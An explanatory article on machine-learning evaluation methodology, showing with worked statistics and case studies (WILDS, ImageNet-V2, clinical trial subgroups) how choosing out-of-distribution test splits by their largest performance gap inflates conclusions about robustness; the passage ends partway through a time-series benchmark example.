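# Picking test environments for out-of-distribution evaluation: how selecting splits by their performance gap biases conclusions about robustness

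## What is an out-of-distribution test, and who decides which data are "out"?

Out-of-distribution evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model works on data from a source that contributed nothing to its training. Researchers use it to estimate robustness, such as whether a classifier built from the records of three hospitals will still work at a fourth, or whether a model fitted to old satellite images will still work on new ones. The result depends on both the model and the data set aside for the test. One of several ways to choose those data is to look at where the model did worst, but this biases conclusions about robustness.

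### A tumour classifier at five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets for studying differences between training and test data. One of them has about 450,000 image patches, cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Each hospital is an *environment*, meaning a group of data with a common origin (other authors write "domain" or "site"). A *split* assigns the environments to training, to validation (tuning the model and deciding when to stop training) and to the final test. Here three hospitals are used for training, the fourth for validation and the fifth for the test.

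Data from the training hospitals are *in-distribution* (ID), and data from the held-out hospitals are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the usual baseline, which minimizes the average loss over the pooled training data and ignores which hospital each patch came from. The network correctly classified 93.2% of patches from the training hospitals that were not used in training, 84.9% of patches from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. Guessing would give 50%. The *shift gap* is ID performance minus OOD performance for the same training procedure. It is 8.3 points at the fourth hospital and 22.9 at the fifth. The fourth hospital's figure somewhat understates the gap, because the team stopped each training run where accuracy at that hospital peaked.

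These are averages over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights and the order of the data. At the fifth hospital, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the runs. The *standard error* of an average is how much it would typically vary if all ten runs were repeated with new seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by √10, which is about 2.0 points here. The standard error of the gap is roughly 2.6 points if ID and OOD accuracy vary independently.

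The choice of test cases adds error beyond the randomness in training. For *n* independent patches and accuracy *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which for the fifth hospital's 85,054 patches is a negligible 0.16 points. But the patches are far from independent, because they come from only ten slides and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Tumour tissue is also spread so unevenly that Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, found that dividing these data by slide would leave the share of tumour patches anywhere between 0.1% and 83%. The effective sample size is probably closer to ten than to 85,000. A standard error computed within one hospital also doesn't account for how that hospital differs from a sixth.

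The 70% figure also no longer reflects what models can do. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.3% at the same fifth hospital, using image features from a network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. A small neural network using the same features reached only 81.1%. Training from scratch still gives something like the old result. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6% in-distribution, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. The shift gap therefore depends as much on the training procedure as on the hospital.

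### New environments and neglected groups

Koh and colleagues distinguish two settings using the following notation. *P_d* is the distribution of data in environment *d*, and *q_d* is the share of the data that comes from that environment, so the overall distribution is the mixture Σ *q_d P_d*.

In *domain generalization*, the training data contain nothing from the test environments. For example, the tumour classifier is trained without any data from the fifth hospital. In *subpopulation shift*, the training data contain every test environment, but in different proportions. The WILDS example is a classifier of toxic online comments, where each group consists of comments that mention one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The ERM model's accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst group, when toxic and harmless comments were scored separately and the lower accuracy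 was used.

Studies of domain generalization usually report average performance on the held-out data, while studies of subpopulation shift usually report performance on the worst group. The second practice picks a group by its result, but this selection is part of the metric, and readers can see it in the name "worst-group accuracy". Readers who see "accuracy at an unseen hospital" don't expect the hospital to have been chosen for its low accuracy.

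### "Out" is a decision

Nothing in an image patch marks it as out-of-distribution. Researchers have drawn the line through the same five hospitals in quite different places:

- Koh and colleagues tune on the fourth hospital and test on the fifth.
- *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* pools the fourth and fifth into a single target population.
- *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) treats them as two separate OOD sites, on the ground that the other three hospitals share a scanner and these two each use a different one.
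- Koyun trains on every hospital in turn and tests on each of the others, which makes 20 ordered pairs.
- *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) holds out no hospital at all. It divides the patients of each one between training, validation and test, so the whole dataset is in-distribution.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) calls the notion of OOD ambiguous and notes that anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices. It considers a tighter definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold fixed by the user. This removes the ambiguity but makes the label depend on the model. With a threshold of 80%, the fifth hospital is OOD for the network that Koh and colleagues trained but not for the classifier of Zheng and colleagues. An assessment catalogue,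 *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes a more practical approach, telling developers who create artificial OOD data by splitting a dataset to justify the criterion and document the splits.

### Five rules for choosing

One way to decide which data are "out" is to use a reason from outside the data, such as where or when the model will be used. In the satellite-image part of WILDS, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, because users would apply such a model to future images. A split can also hold out another country or type of institution. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) trains on four hospitals and holds out two others to represent a small and a medium-sized site. Choosing a split this way requires only background facts such as dates, places and equipment. The result measures how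 well the procedure works for a particular use, such as on later images or at a small hospital.

Whether that is the right question depends on how the model will be used. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions of death after heart-valve implantation and points out that poor results on unfamiliar patients may matter little if the model will stay where its developers built it. Those results matter a great deal if the model is about to move to the hospital those patients attend.

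Test data can be chosen by how distinct the inputs are. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. This rule considers the inputs (images, ages, laboratory values) but not model performance. The resulting test measures how far performance falls where the data look least familiar.

Sometimes performance doesn't fall in the held-out environment. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using regions of the United States as environments. They held out the South because its demographics appeared the most distinct. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor (0.5 is guessing). In the South, an ERM model that had seen no southern patients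 scored 0.879, a model trained only on southern patients scored 0.852, and one trained on all regions scored 0.878. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was likely not OOD and that it was unfair to judge methods for closing a gap where none existed. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means they labeled the South OOD without looking at performance and then withdrew the label because of performance.

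The wildlife dataset in WILDS contains photographs from 323 automatic cameras, which Koh and colleagues divided at random into 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. A random draw uses only the list of environments, and the test result estimates performance at a typical new camera from the same population. With 48 test cameras, a researcher can also measure how much performance varies between cameras and calculate a standard error for the average. With five hospitals, drawing one at random is still fair, but the result describes only the hospital that happened to be drawn.

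For small collections, it is better to use *leave-one-environment-out*, which holds out each environment in turn, trains on the rest, and reports every result, so nobody has to choose a test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built their test suite DomainBed this way. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes it as still the standard protocol there. The average estimates the same quantity as a test on randomly drawn environments, provided that the available environments resemble a sample from some wider population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that assumption when they discuss leave-one-environment-out as a way of choosing between models. They assume that training and test environments come from a common "meta-distribution", and the goal is good expected performance under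 it.

The individual results can matter more than the average. On a DomainBed dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, ERM got 97.8% right when photographs were the unseen style and 78.0% when cartoons were. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) holds out each of eight research centres in turn. Its predictions of patients' starting level on a disease trajectory explained 62% of the variance at the best held-out centre and 3% at the worst, with an average of 32%. Testing at only one centre could have made the model look useful or useless, depending on the centre. Rotation takes more computing time, and its results are not fully independent because any two rounds share most of their training data.

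In *gap-based selection*, a researcher scores a *reference model* on all the *candidate environments*, meaning every environment that could have served as the test, and keeps the one with the largest observed gap. This method uses the labels and the model's predictions on the same data that will become the test. It measures only how badly the reference model did in the worst candidate environment. Benchmark builders can apply the same rule to whole datasets, keeping those that show large gaps.

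The other four rules are forms of *outcome-blind assignment*, meaning a researcher can apply them before anyone has trained a model. In practice, researchers mix outcome-blind reasons with knowledge of earlier results. Zhang and colleagues tested chest X-ray models on the PadChest dataset both because it was the only one from outside the United States and because earlier work had found it the hardest to transfer to. Choosing by geography alone would have led to the same dataset, but a reader cannot tell whether they would have kept it if the earlier scores had been good.

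### One set of results, used twice

Gap-based selection uses the same results to choose the test and to report the finding. Suppose a team scores a model at five hospitals, keeps the one where accuracy fell most, and reports that fall as the one to expect at a new hospital. Some of the fall is *estimation noise*, which would change with new test cases or a new training run, and choosing the largest fall favours hospitals where noise lowered the measured accuracy. Some of it is *between-environment variation*, real differences between hospitals that remain however much data the team collects, and the worst of five hospitals is not typical. Both make the reported fall larger than the team should expect at an ordinary new hospital. The size of this bias depends on how many candidates there were and how much they varied.

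Medical statisticians know this problem from clinical trials, where researchers are tempted to search for a group of patients in whom a drug failed. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, retells the standard warning, which comes from the ISIS-2 trial. Some 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks received either aspirin or a placebo. After a month, 804 patients in the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, against 1,016 in the placebo group, a 23% reduction that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The investigators then sorted the patients by astrological sign and combined the signs with the least promising results. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, so aspirin appeared to do nothing for them, while it appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

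Regulators have acted on subgroup findings similar to the one about aspirin and Libras. A 1978 trial of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had suffered a brief stroke-like attack. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US Food and Drug Administration then approved the treatment for men only, and did not include women until 1998.

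The remedy in trials is to commit in advance. Peto would take a single subgroup analysis somewhat more seriously if the investigators had named it in the protocol and predicted the direction of the difference. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* recommends making the same commitment before the trial's database closes and reporting the test for every named subgroup, whatever the result. In out-of-distribution evaluation, an outcome-blind split corresponds to naming the subgroup in the protocol, and leave-one-environment-out corresponds to reporting every subgroup.

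The comparison is imperfect because hospitals do differ in their scanners, stains and patients. Birth signs have no bearing on aspirin, so the Libra and Gemini result is entirely noise and would very likely not recur in a second trial. A team that tested new slides from the hospital with the largest gap might well find a large gap again, but it would still be wrong to present that gap as the one to expect at the next hospital.

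## How can picking the largest gap produce a shift that is not there?

Suppose a model is equally accurate at every hospital, so no shift exists. A team tests it on a few hundred patients at each of several hospitals. Chance raises some of the measured accuracies and lowers others, so if the team keeps only the hospital with the lowest measured accuracy, it will nearly always report a positive shift gap.

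### Ten hospitals with no real differences

Let *K* be the number of candidate environments. The measured gap in environment *k* is *g_k* + *e_k*, where *g_k* is the true gap and *e_k* is estimation noise. Suppose that every true gap is zero and that the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Any single measured gap is then unbiased, because over many repetitions it would average zero. The largest of the *K* gaps is biased. Each noise term is *s* times a standard normal variable, so the largest gap has expectation

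*m_K* × *s*,

where *m_K* is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal variables.

The value of *m_K* comes from a short calculation. The largest of *K* independent variables lies below *x* only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(*x*)^*K*, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging *x* over that density gives

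*m_K* = ∫ *x* · *K* · Φ(*x*)^(*K*−1) · φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the normal density (the bell curve). Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula for any rank, which a computer can evaluate numerically. The result is 0 for one environment, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

The bias can arise even when the errors aren't normally distributed. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments that compare several treatments, derives it from Jensen's inequality. Because the maximum is a convex function, the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations. In the hospital case, the errors don't cancel because bad luck at one hospital can lead the team to choose it, while a hospital with good luck is just passed over.

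Suppose a model is tested at ten hospitals with 500 patients each, and its true accuracy is 85% at all of them. The standard error at each hospital is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. The expected largest gap is 1.54 standard errors, or 2.5 points. On average, a team that picks the hospital with the largest gap would report 85% accuracy in-distribution and 82.5% out-of-distribution, even though the model's true accuracy is the same at every hospital.

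A significance test gives little protection if it doesn't account for how the hospital was chosen. At a hospital chosen in advance, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Ten independent tests all avoid a false alarm with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one hospital shows a "significant" drop. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of hospitals.

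| Candidate hospitals | *m_K* | Expected largest gap (points) | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 | 64% |

The expected gap grows quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly. A team with five candidates already has more than half the bias it would have with twenty.

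These figures assume that in-distribution accuracy is known exactly. An error in it would move all ten gaps by the same amount, which would make the result less certain but would not change which hospital is chosen or the expected gap.

The assumption of normal noise matters more in small samples. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved that for independent noise of any shape, the expected maximum is at most √((*K*−1)/(2*K*)) × √*V*, where *V* is the sum of the *K* noise variances. For the ten hospitals this limit is 3.4 points, so 2.5 can't be very far off. If the errors can depend on each other in any way, the limit rises to 4.8 points.

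The normal formula can also overstate the bias. In one experiment, Viakhirev and colleagues picked the best of eight digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, scoring each on its own eight images. A normal model with matching variances predicted that the winner's score would exceed the best classifier's true accuracy by 7.6 points, but the measured excess was 2.1 points. The classifiers were already close to 100% accurate, so luck could raise a score only slightly. Gap-based selection picks the lowest accuracies, which the 100% limit does not constrain in this way. The normal approximation is also good at 500 patients per hospital.

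Choosing by the measured gap also favours the environments with the least data. If one of the ten hospitals has only 50 patients, its standard error is 5 points instead of 1.6, and it will have the largest measured gap about a third of the time rather than a tenth.

Selection can also bias a result when there is only one candidate. Suppose a team tests a single hospital and publishes only if the drop is significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is zero and the test uses 500 patients, the published gaps will average 3.3 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a similar case for automatic changes to a language-model system. If a change makes the system worse by an amount *e*, and the measurement noise has standard deviation *e*, the change will sometimes look like an improvement. When it does, the measurement overstates its value by 1.53*e* on average.

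### Real differences between hospitals

Real hospitals do differ, and the calculation can include this. Let the true gaps vary normally around zero with standard deviation *t*. A mean of zero implies that the model does as well at the average held-out hospital as at the hospitals it was trained on. The measured gaps then have variance *t*² + *s*², and the largest of them averages

*m_K* × √(*t*² + *s*²).

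Part of this is real. When true gaps and noise are both normal, the expected true gap at a hospital is a fixed share of its measured gap, namely *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), and noise accounts for the rest. The selected gap therefore divides into

- a real part, *m_K* × *t*² / √(*t*² + *s*²), and
- a noise part, *m_K* × *s*² / √(*t*² + *s*²).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an equivalent formula for the noise part, (1 − *h*²) · σ · κ_*K*, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, κ_*K* is the same expected maximum, and *h*² is the share of the variance that is real. The notation comes from animal and plant breeders, who use *h*² to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

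If *t* is 2 points in the ten-hospital example, the largest measured gap averages 3.9 points, of which 2.4 are real and 1.5 are noise.

The 1.5 points are an example of the *winner's curse*. The most extreme of several noisy estimates tends to be one that error has made look more extreme than it is. If the team repeated the test with 500 new patients at the same hospital, the expected gap would be 2.4 points rather than 3.9, although neither the hospital nor the model has changed. This is *regression to the mean*, and it applies to the other hospitals too. If the model seemed to do 3 points better at one of them than in-distribution, it would on average do only 1.8 points better on new patients there.

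The remaining 2.4 points are a real weakness at the chosen hospital, and a team planning to use the model there should expect that gap. But the average gap across hospitals is zero, and so is the expected gap at the next hospital. Collecting more patients doesn't remove this difference, because the chosen hospital itself is unusual.

| Patients per hospital | Average largest gap (points) | Real part | Noise part |
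|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |

More patients remove the noise, but the real part of the reported gap grows, because better measurements help the team find the hospital that is truly worst. With unlimited patients, the team still reports a gap of 3.1 points when the average gap is zero. The confidence interval would be extremely narrow and correct for that hospital, but it would not estimate the gap at any other hospital.

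The size of the bias therefore depends on what the reported gap is meant to estimate. *Valuing Winners* makes a similar distinction for experiments, where analysts compare the winning estimate with either the winner's true value or the value of the truly best treatment. In the example with 500 patients, the reported gap of 3.9 points is 1.5 points too high for the chosen hospital and less than 1 point too high for the truly worst of the ten. For a new hospital, all 3.9 points are error. Shrinkage (pulling the estimate toward the average) and sample splitting (choosing the hospital on some patients and reporting the gap on others) can remove the noise, but neither makes the chosen hospital typical.

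If the true average gap isn't zero, selection adds the same amounts to it, which exaggerates a shift that exists. With a true average gap of 5 points, the team would report 8.9.

The real differences may also be far from normally distributed, for example when one hospital uses an unusual scanner. The largest gap can then be much too large for noise to explain. The tumour classifier in WILDS had a gap of 22.9 points at the fifth hospital, with a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. If the classifier were equally accurate at all five hospitals, a standard error of that size would produce a largest gap of about 3 points on average. The standard error leaves out variation between slides, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the gap, so most of the 22.9 points are probably real for that classifier at that hospital. Noise matters most when the gaps are a few points wide and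 each environment has a few hundred independent cases, as in the ten-hospital example.

### Noise from test cases and noise from training

The standard error of 1.6 points assumes 500 independent patients. Suppose instead that the 500 cases are scans from 100 patients, five each, and that the model's successes on two scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 500 scans carry as much information as 167 independent ones, the standard error rises to 2.8 points, and the expected largest gap among ten equal hospitals rises from 2.5 points to 4.3. A team that ignores the clustering when it calculates *s* from the scans will also attribute much of the noise to real differences between hospitals. The tumour patches in WILDS are a more extreme case of the same clustering.

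Different environments also can't share test cases, and this makes selection noisier than it is in an ordinary comparison of models. Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect by picking the best of eight configurations of a language model with a total budget of 64 test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they compared two designs:

- When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points on average.
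- When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points.

Most of this difference presumably comes from having 64 questions per configuration instead of eight. Using the same questions for every configuration also helps, because a hard question lowers every score and so has less influence on which configuration scores highest. A team comparing hospitals has to use separate cases because each hospital has different patients.

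Training also adds noise, as the ten WILDS training runs showed, and how much of it affects the choice of hospital depends on the design. If the team trains one model and tests it at every candidate hospital, a generally poor run lowers accuracy everywhere, including in-distribution, so much of the effect cancels when the gap is calculated. Only the part specific to a hospital can change which one has the largest gap. If the team holds out each hospital in turn, every candidate has its own training run, and much less of the noise cancels. Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise in both designs.

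Removing test-case noise takes a different kind of repetition from removing training noise. Suppose that, in the earlier example, training adds 1.5 points of noise that is independent for each hospital. The largest gap then averages 4.6 points, of which 2.1 are real, 1.3 come from the sample of patients and 1.2 come from training.

| What the team does next | Error that drops out | Expected gap (points) |
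|---|---|---|
| Reports the original result | None | 4.6 |
| Tests the same trained model on new patients at the chosen hospital | Test sampling | 3.2 |
| Retrains with new seeds and tests on the same patients | Training randomness | 3.4 |
| Retrains and tests on new patients at the chosen hospital | Both kinds of noise | 2.1 |
| Retrains and tests at another hospital, picked at random | Noise and untypicality | 0 |

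Retraining with new seeds is often the easiest of these checks because it needs no new data. But it doesn't correct for an unusual sample of test patients if the retrained models tend to make mistakes on the same patients. A gap that persists across ten seeds may still shrink when the models are tested on new patients.

### Noisy matching in ImageNet-V2

The best measured case of noisy selection inflating a gap comes from image classification. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers competed on the same test images for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a replica, ImageNet-V2, to test whether the models would do as well on new images of the same kind. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, and chose images uploaded during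 a similar period.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for any model's accuracy is at most about ±1 point, so the sampling of test images couldn't explain the drop. Overfitting to the old test set probably wasn't the cause either, since the ranking of the models barely changed and each point gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, despite their efforts to keep the difficulty equal.

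Those efforts relied on human judgement. Recht and colleagues showed crowd workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select those in a given class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the fraction who selected it is its *selection frequency*. For each class, the team estimated how selection frequencies were distributed among the original images, then drew ten new images from the Flickr pool to match it.

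Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found the flaw in this procedure in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select a photograph. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool was largely unfiltered and contained many poor matches. Suppose an original image and a Flickr image both have a measured frequency of 75%. The Flickr image's measured frequency is more likely to be too high by chance, because most images in its pool have lower true frequencies. The original image may well have a true frequency above 75%. When new workers judge the two images, each measured frequency tends to move toward the mean of its own pool.

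Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The fair coins that remain have the same record as the coins that always land heads, but in ten more flips they will average five heads.

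They also worked out a simple mathematical model, in which the true frequencies in the original set and the Flickr pool follow two related beta distributions (a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1). If the pool's distribution has parameters α and β, then with *n* workers per image, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the replica has the distribution that the team wanted, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. When α and β both equal 2, as in their illustration, ten workers per image give a replica in which 29% of the images are effectively unfiltered. Forty workers would reduce this to 9%. Adding more images with the same number of workers per image would not change the percentage.

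To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image, mixing original and replica images in the same grids. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the replica. The new figures were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the replica's apparent 2-point advantage became a 4.5-point deficit. Both figures rose, probably because the second study paid more and admitted only workers with good records.

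Changing the workers could have affected the comparison, so the team also looked for the bias in the data that Recht and colleagues had collected. When the team repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were the cause. They also matched images using five workers' judgements and found that the five workers' average was 2 to 3 points too high when checked against the judgements they had set aside.

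Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the models would have been on a replica with the right selection frequencies. The original drop, averaged over models, was 11.7 points. They corrected it in three ways:

- Reweighting the replica by the new 40-worker frequencies reduced the drop to 5.7 points. This correction is incomplete, since frequencies from 40 workers still contain some noise.
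- The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced it to 4.6 points.
- A statistical model of the true frequencies and of how accuracy depends on them reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

On the last estimate, the mismatch in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The first correction removes about half of the drop with few modelling assumptions, while the remaining reduction depends more on the statistics. The correction could also be too small. Engstrom and colleagues didn't model the tendency of some workers to select more images than others. They also point out that the original images had passed two rounds of human filtering, years apart, while the new ones passed only one.

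Recht and colleagues selected images for ImageNet-V2 using workers' judgements, a noisy proxy for difficulty, and they were trying to avoid a gap. In gap-based selection, the model's own errors determine the choice, so noise enters the reported gap directly rather than through the relationship between human judgements and model accuracy. The 8.1 points are therefore good evidence that noisy selection can inflate a gap, but they don't show how much gap-based selection has inflated any other benchmark.

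The proxy still had a strong effect on measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues drew two other test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original set when they used images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher when they used the ten most-selected images in each class. The same pool could therefore show a large shift, a small one or none, depending on the rule for choosing images.

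### The dispute over the remaining drop

Other researchers have continued to treat ImageNet-V2 as a real shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used it as one of seven natural shifts in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 models. They argued that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap, because human reviewers had checked the labels and people do equally well on the old and new images.

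Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested people on both sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained themselves to recognise the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it matched anything in the picture. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1 point. The models lost 5 to 8 points under the same scoring, and one trained on a billion Instagram images still fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

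This result is compatible with the correction by Engstrom and colleagues. It shows that a good enough classifier could recognise the new images, but not that the two sets have equal selection frequencies. A photograph that slightly fewer crowd workers select may be harder for a network but still easy for someone with weeks of practice, a written guide to the classes and 100 example images of each. The noisy matching probably made the replica harder than its builders intended, and networks are more sensitive to that kind of difficulty than trained people are. On this reading, the networks do have a weakness, but the original drop of 11 to 14 points is a poor measure of how much accuracy they lose on new images with the same selection frequencies as the old ones.

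Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, proposed a different explanation. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual scoring counts only one label as correct. They found more than one valid label for about 48% of the images in ImageNet-V2, against 16% in the original set. Across 315 models, the usual scoring gave drops of roughly 6 to 14 points. Accepting any valid label reduced the drops to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than 1 point. A stricter score, based on whether the model ranks all the valid labels at the top, gave drops of 0 to 6 points. It averages over groups of images with the same number of labels and weights each group equally, so by design it removes the effect of ImageNet-V2 having more multi-label images.

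The difference between 48% and 16% may be partly due to the labelling. The labels for the two sets came from separate projects, and a more thorough search for extra objects will find more of them. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Shankar and colleagues, based on 1,000 images from each set, in which the shares were much closer, at 34.4% and 30.0%. When Shankar and colleagues applied a single labelling procedure to both sets, the models still lost 5 to 8 points. Multiple labels therefore probably explain some of the drop, but less than one would expect from the 48% and 16% figures. Their effect may also overlap with that of selection frequency, so adding the two corrections could count part of the drop twice.

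## Is the environment with the largest drop the most shifted, or only the hardest?

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new ImageNet photographs were slightly harder than the old ones. Any other held-out environment with a low score might also be harder. Adding test cases can't settle the question, because they make the score more precise without showing whether difficulty or distribution shift lowered it.

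Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard cases right at its training hospitals, and no model could do better at any hospital. A fifth of the cases at the training hospitals are hard, so accuracy there is 89%. At a referral hospital, three-fifths are hard, and accuracy falls to 77%. The model is still as accurate on each kind of case, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the harder mix, and local training data wouldn't reduce it. Another hospital has the usual mix of cases but a new scanner, which lowers accuracy to 81%. Adding some local scans to the training data would bring it back to 89%. A team that selects the hospital with the largest gap would choose the referral hospital, even though only the 8-point gap at the other hospital reflects a failure to handle new conditions.

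Let *A* be accuracy at the training hospitals, *a_k* the accuracy at hospital *k* of a model that has never seen its data, and *c_k* the accuracy there of a comparable model that has. The measured gap is then

*A* − *a_k* = (*A* − *c_k*) + (*c_k* − *a_k*),

where the first bracket is the intrinsic difficulty of the hospital's cases and the second is the effect of the shift. If a team tests one model everywhere, *A* is the same for every candidate, so ranking hospitals by their gaps just means ranking them by low accuracy.

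In the earlier example of ten hospitals with 500 patients each, the largest gap averaged 3.9 points, of which 2.4 were real. If difficulty and shift are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, 1.2 of those 2.4 points come from the shift. If the standard deviation of difficulty is twice that of the shift, the shift accounts for about 0.5 points.

### The baseline for a gap

Estimating *c_k* requires labelled data from the held-out environment. Researchers more often compare the OOD score with the same model's score on fresh data from the training environments, which Koh and colleagues call a train-to-train comparison. They illustrate its weakness with a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser,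 even a model trained only on them would score lower, so the train-to-train gap would overstate the effect of the shift.

Koh and colleagues describe five baselines:

| Comparison | Baseline model trains on | Baseline score comes from | Holds difficulty fixed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Training environments | Training environments | No | Very little, since it reuses the same model |
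| Average | All groups | Average over groups, compared with the worst group | No | Very little |
| Random split | A shuffled mix of all environments | The same mix | No | Another training run |
| Mixed-to-test | Training environments plus part of the held-out one | The rest of the held-out one | Yes | Held-out labels, a smaller test set and another training run |
| Test-to-test | The held-out environment only | The held-out environment | Yes | A held-out training set as large as the original one |

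If the held-out environment supplies fewer training cases, the test-to-test baseline is worse for that reason alone, though the comparison otherwise looks the cleanest. None of the WILDS datasets had enough held-out data for it. The mixed-to-test comparison needs less, and a team can keep the training set about the same size by replacing some of the original examples with held-out ones. But one model then has to fit both kinds of data, which may lower the baseline.

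The published WILDS gaps use four of these baselines: mixed-to-test for four datasets, train-to-train for three, average for two and random-split for one. The 22.9-point gap for tumours therefore isn't directly comparable to the 13.7-point gap for wheat, because only the wheat gap holds difficulty fixed.

Train-to-train is easier to defend when there are many environments and the held-out ones are chosen at random, as with the wildlife cameras. The groups are then equally difficult on average, but a single draw can still be uneven. The ERM model classified 62.7% of photographs correctly on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras. But its macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, was higher on validation (37.4) than on test (31.0). Koh and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the mix of classes at each camera. For instance, a smaller share of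 the validation photographs were empty. Which group looks more shifted therefore depends on the metric, even though the cameras were split at random.

### Gaps that no single model could close

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) argue in *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, that both train-to-train and test-to-test comparisons can inflate the gap. Their example is an artificial task in which each signal has a high-frequency and a low-frequency part. The high-frequency part matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The low-frequency part matches it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% in the test environment.

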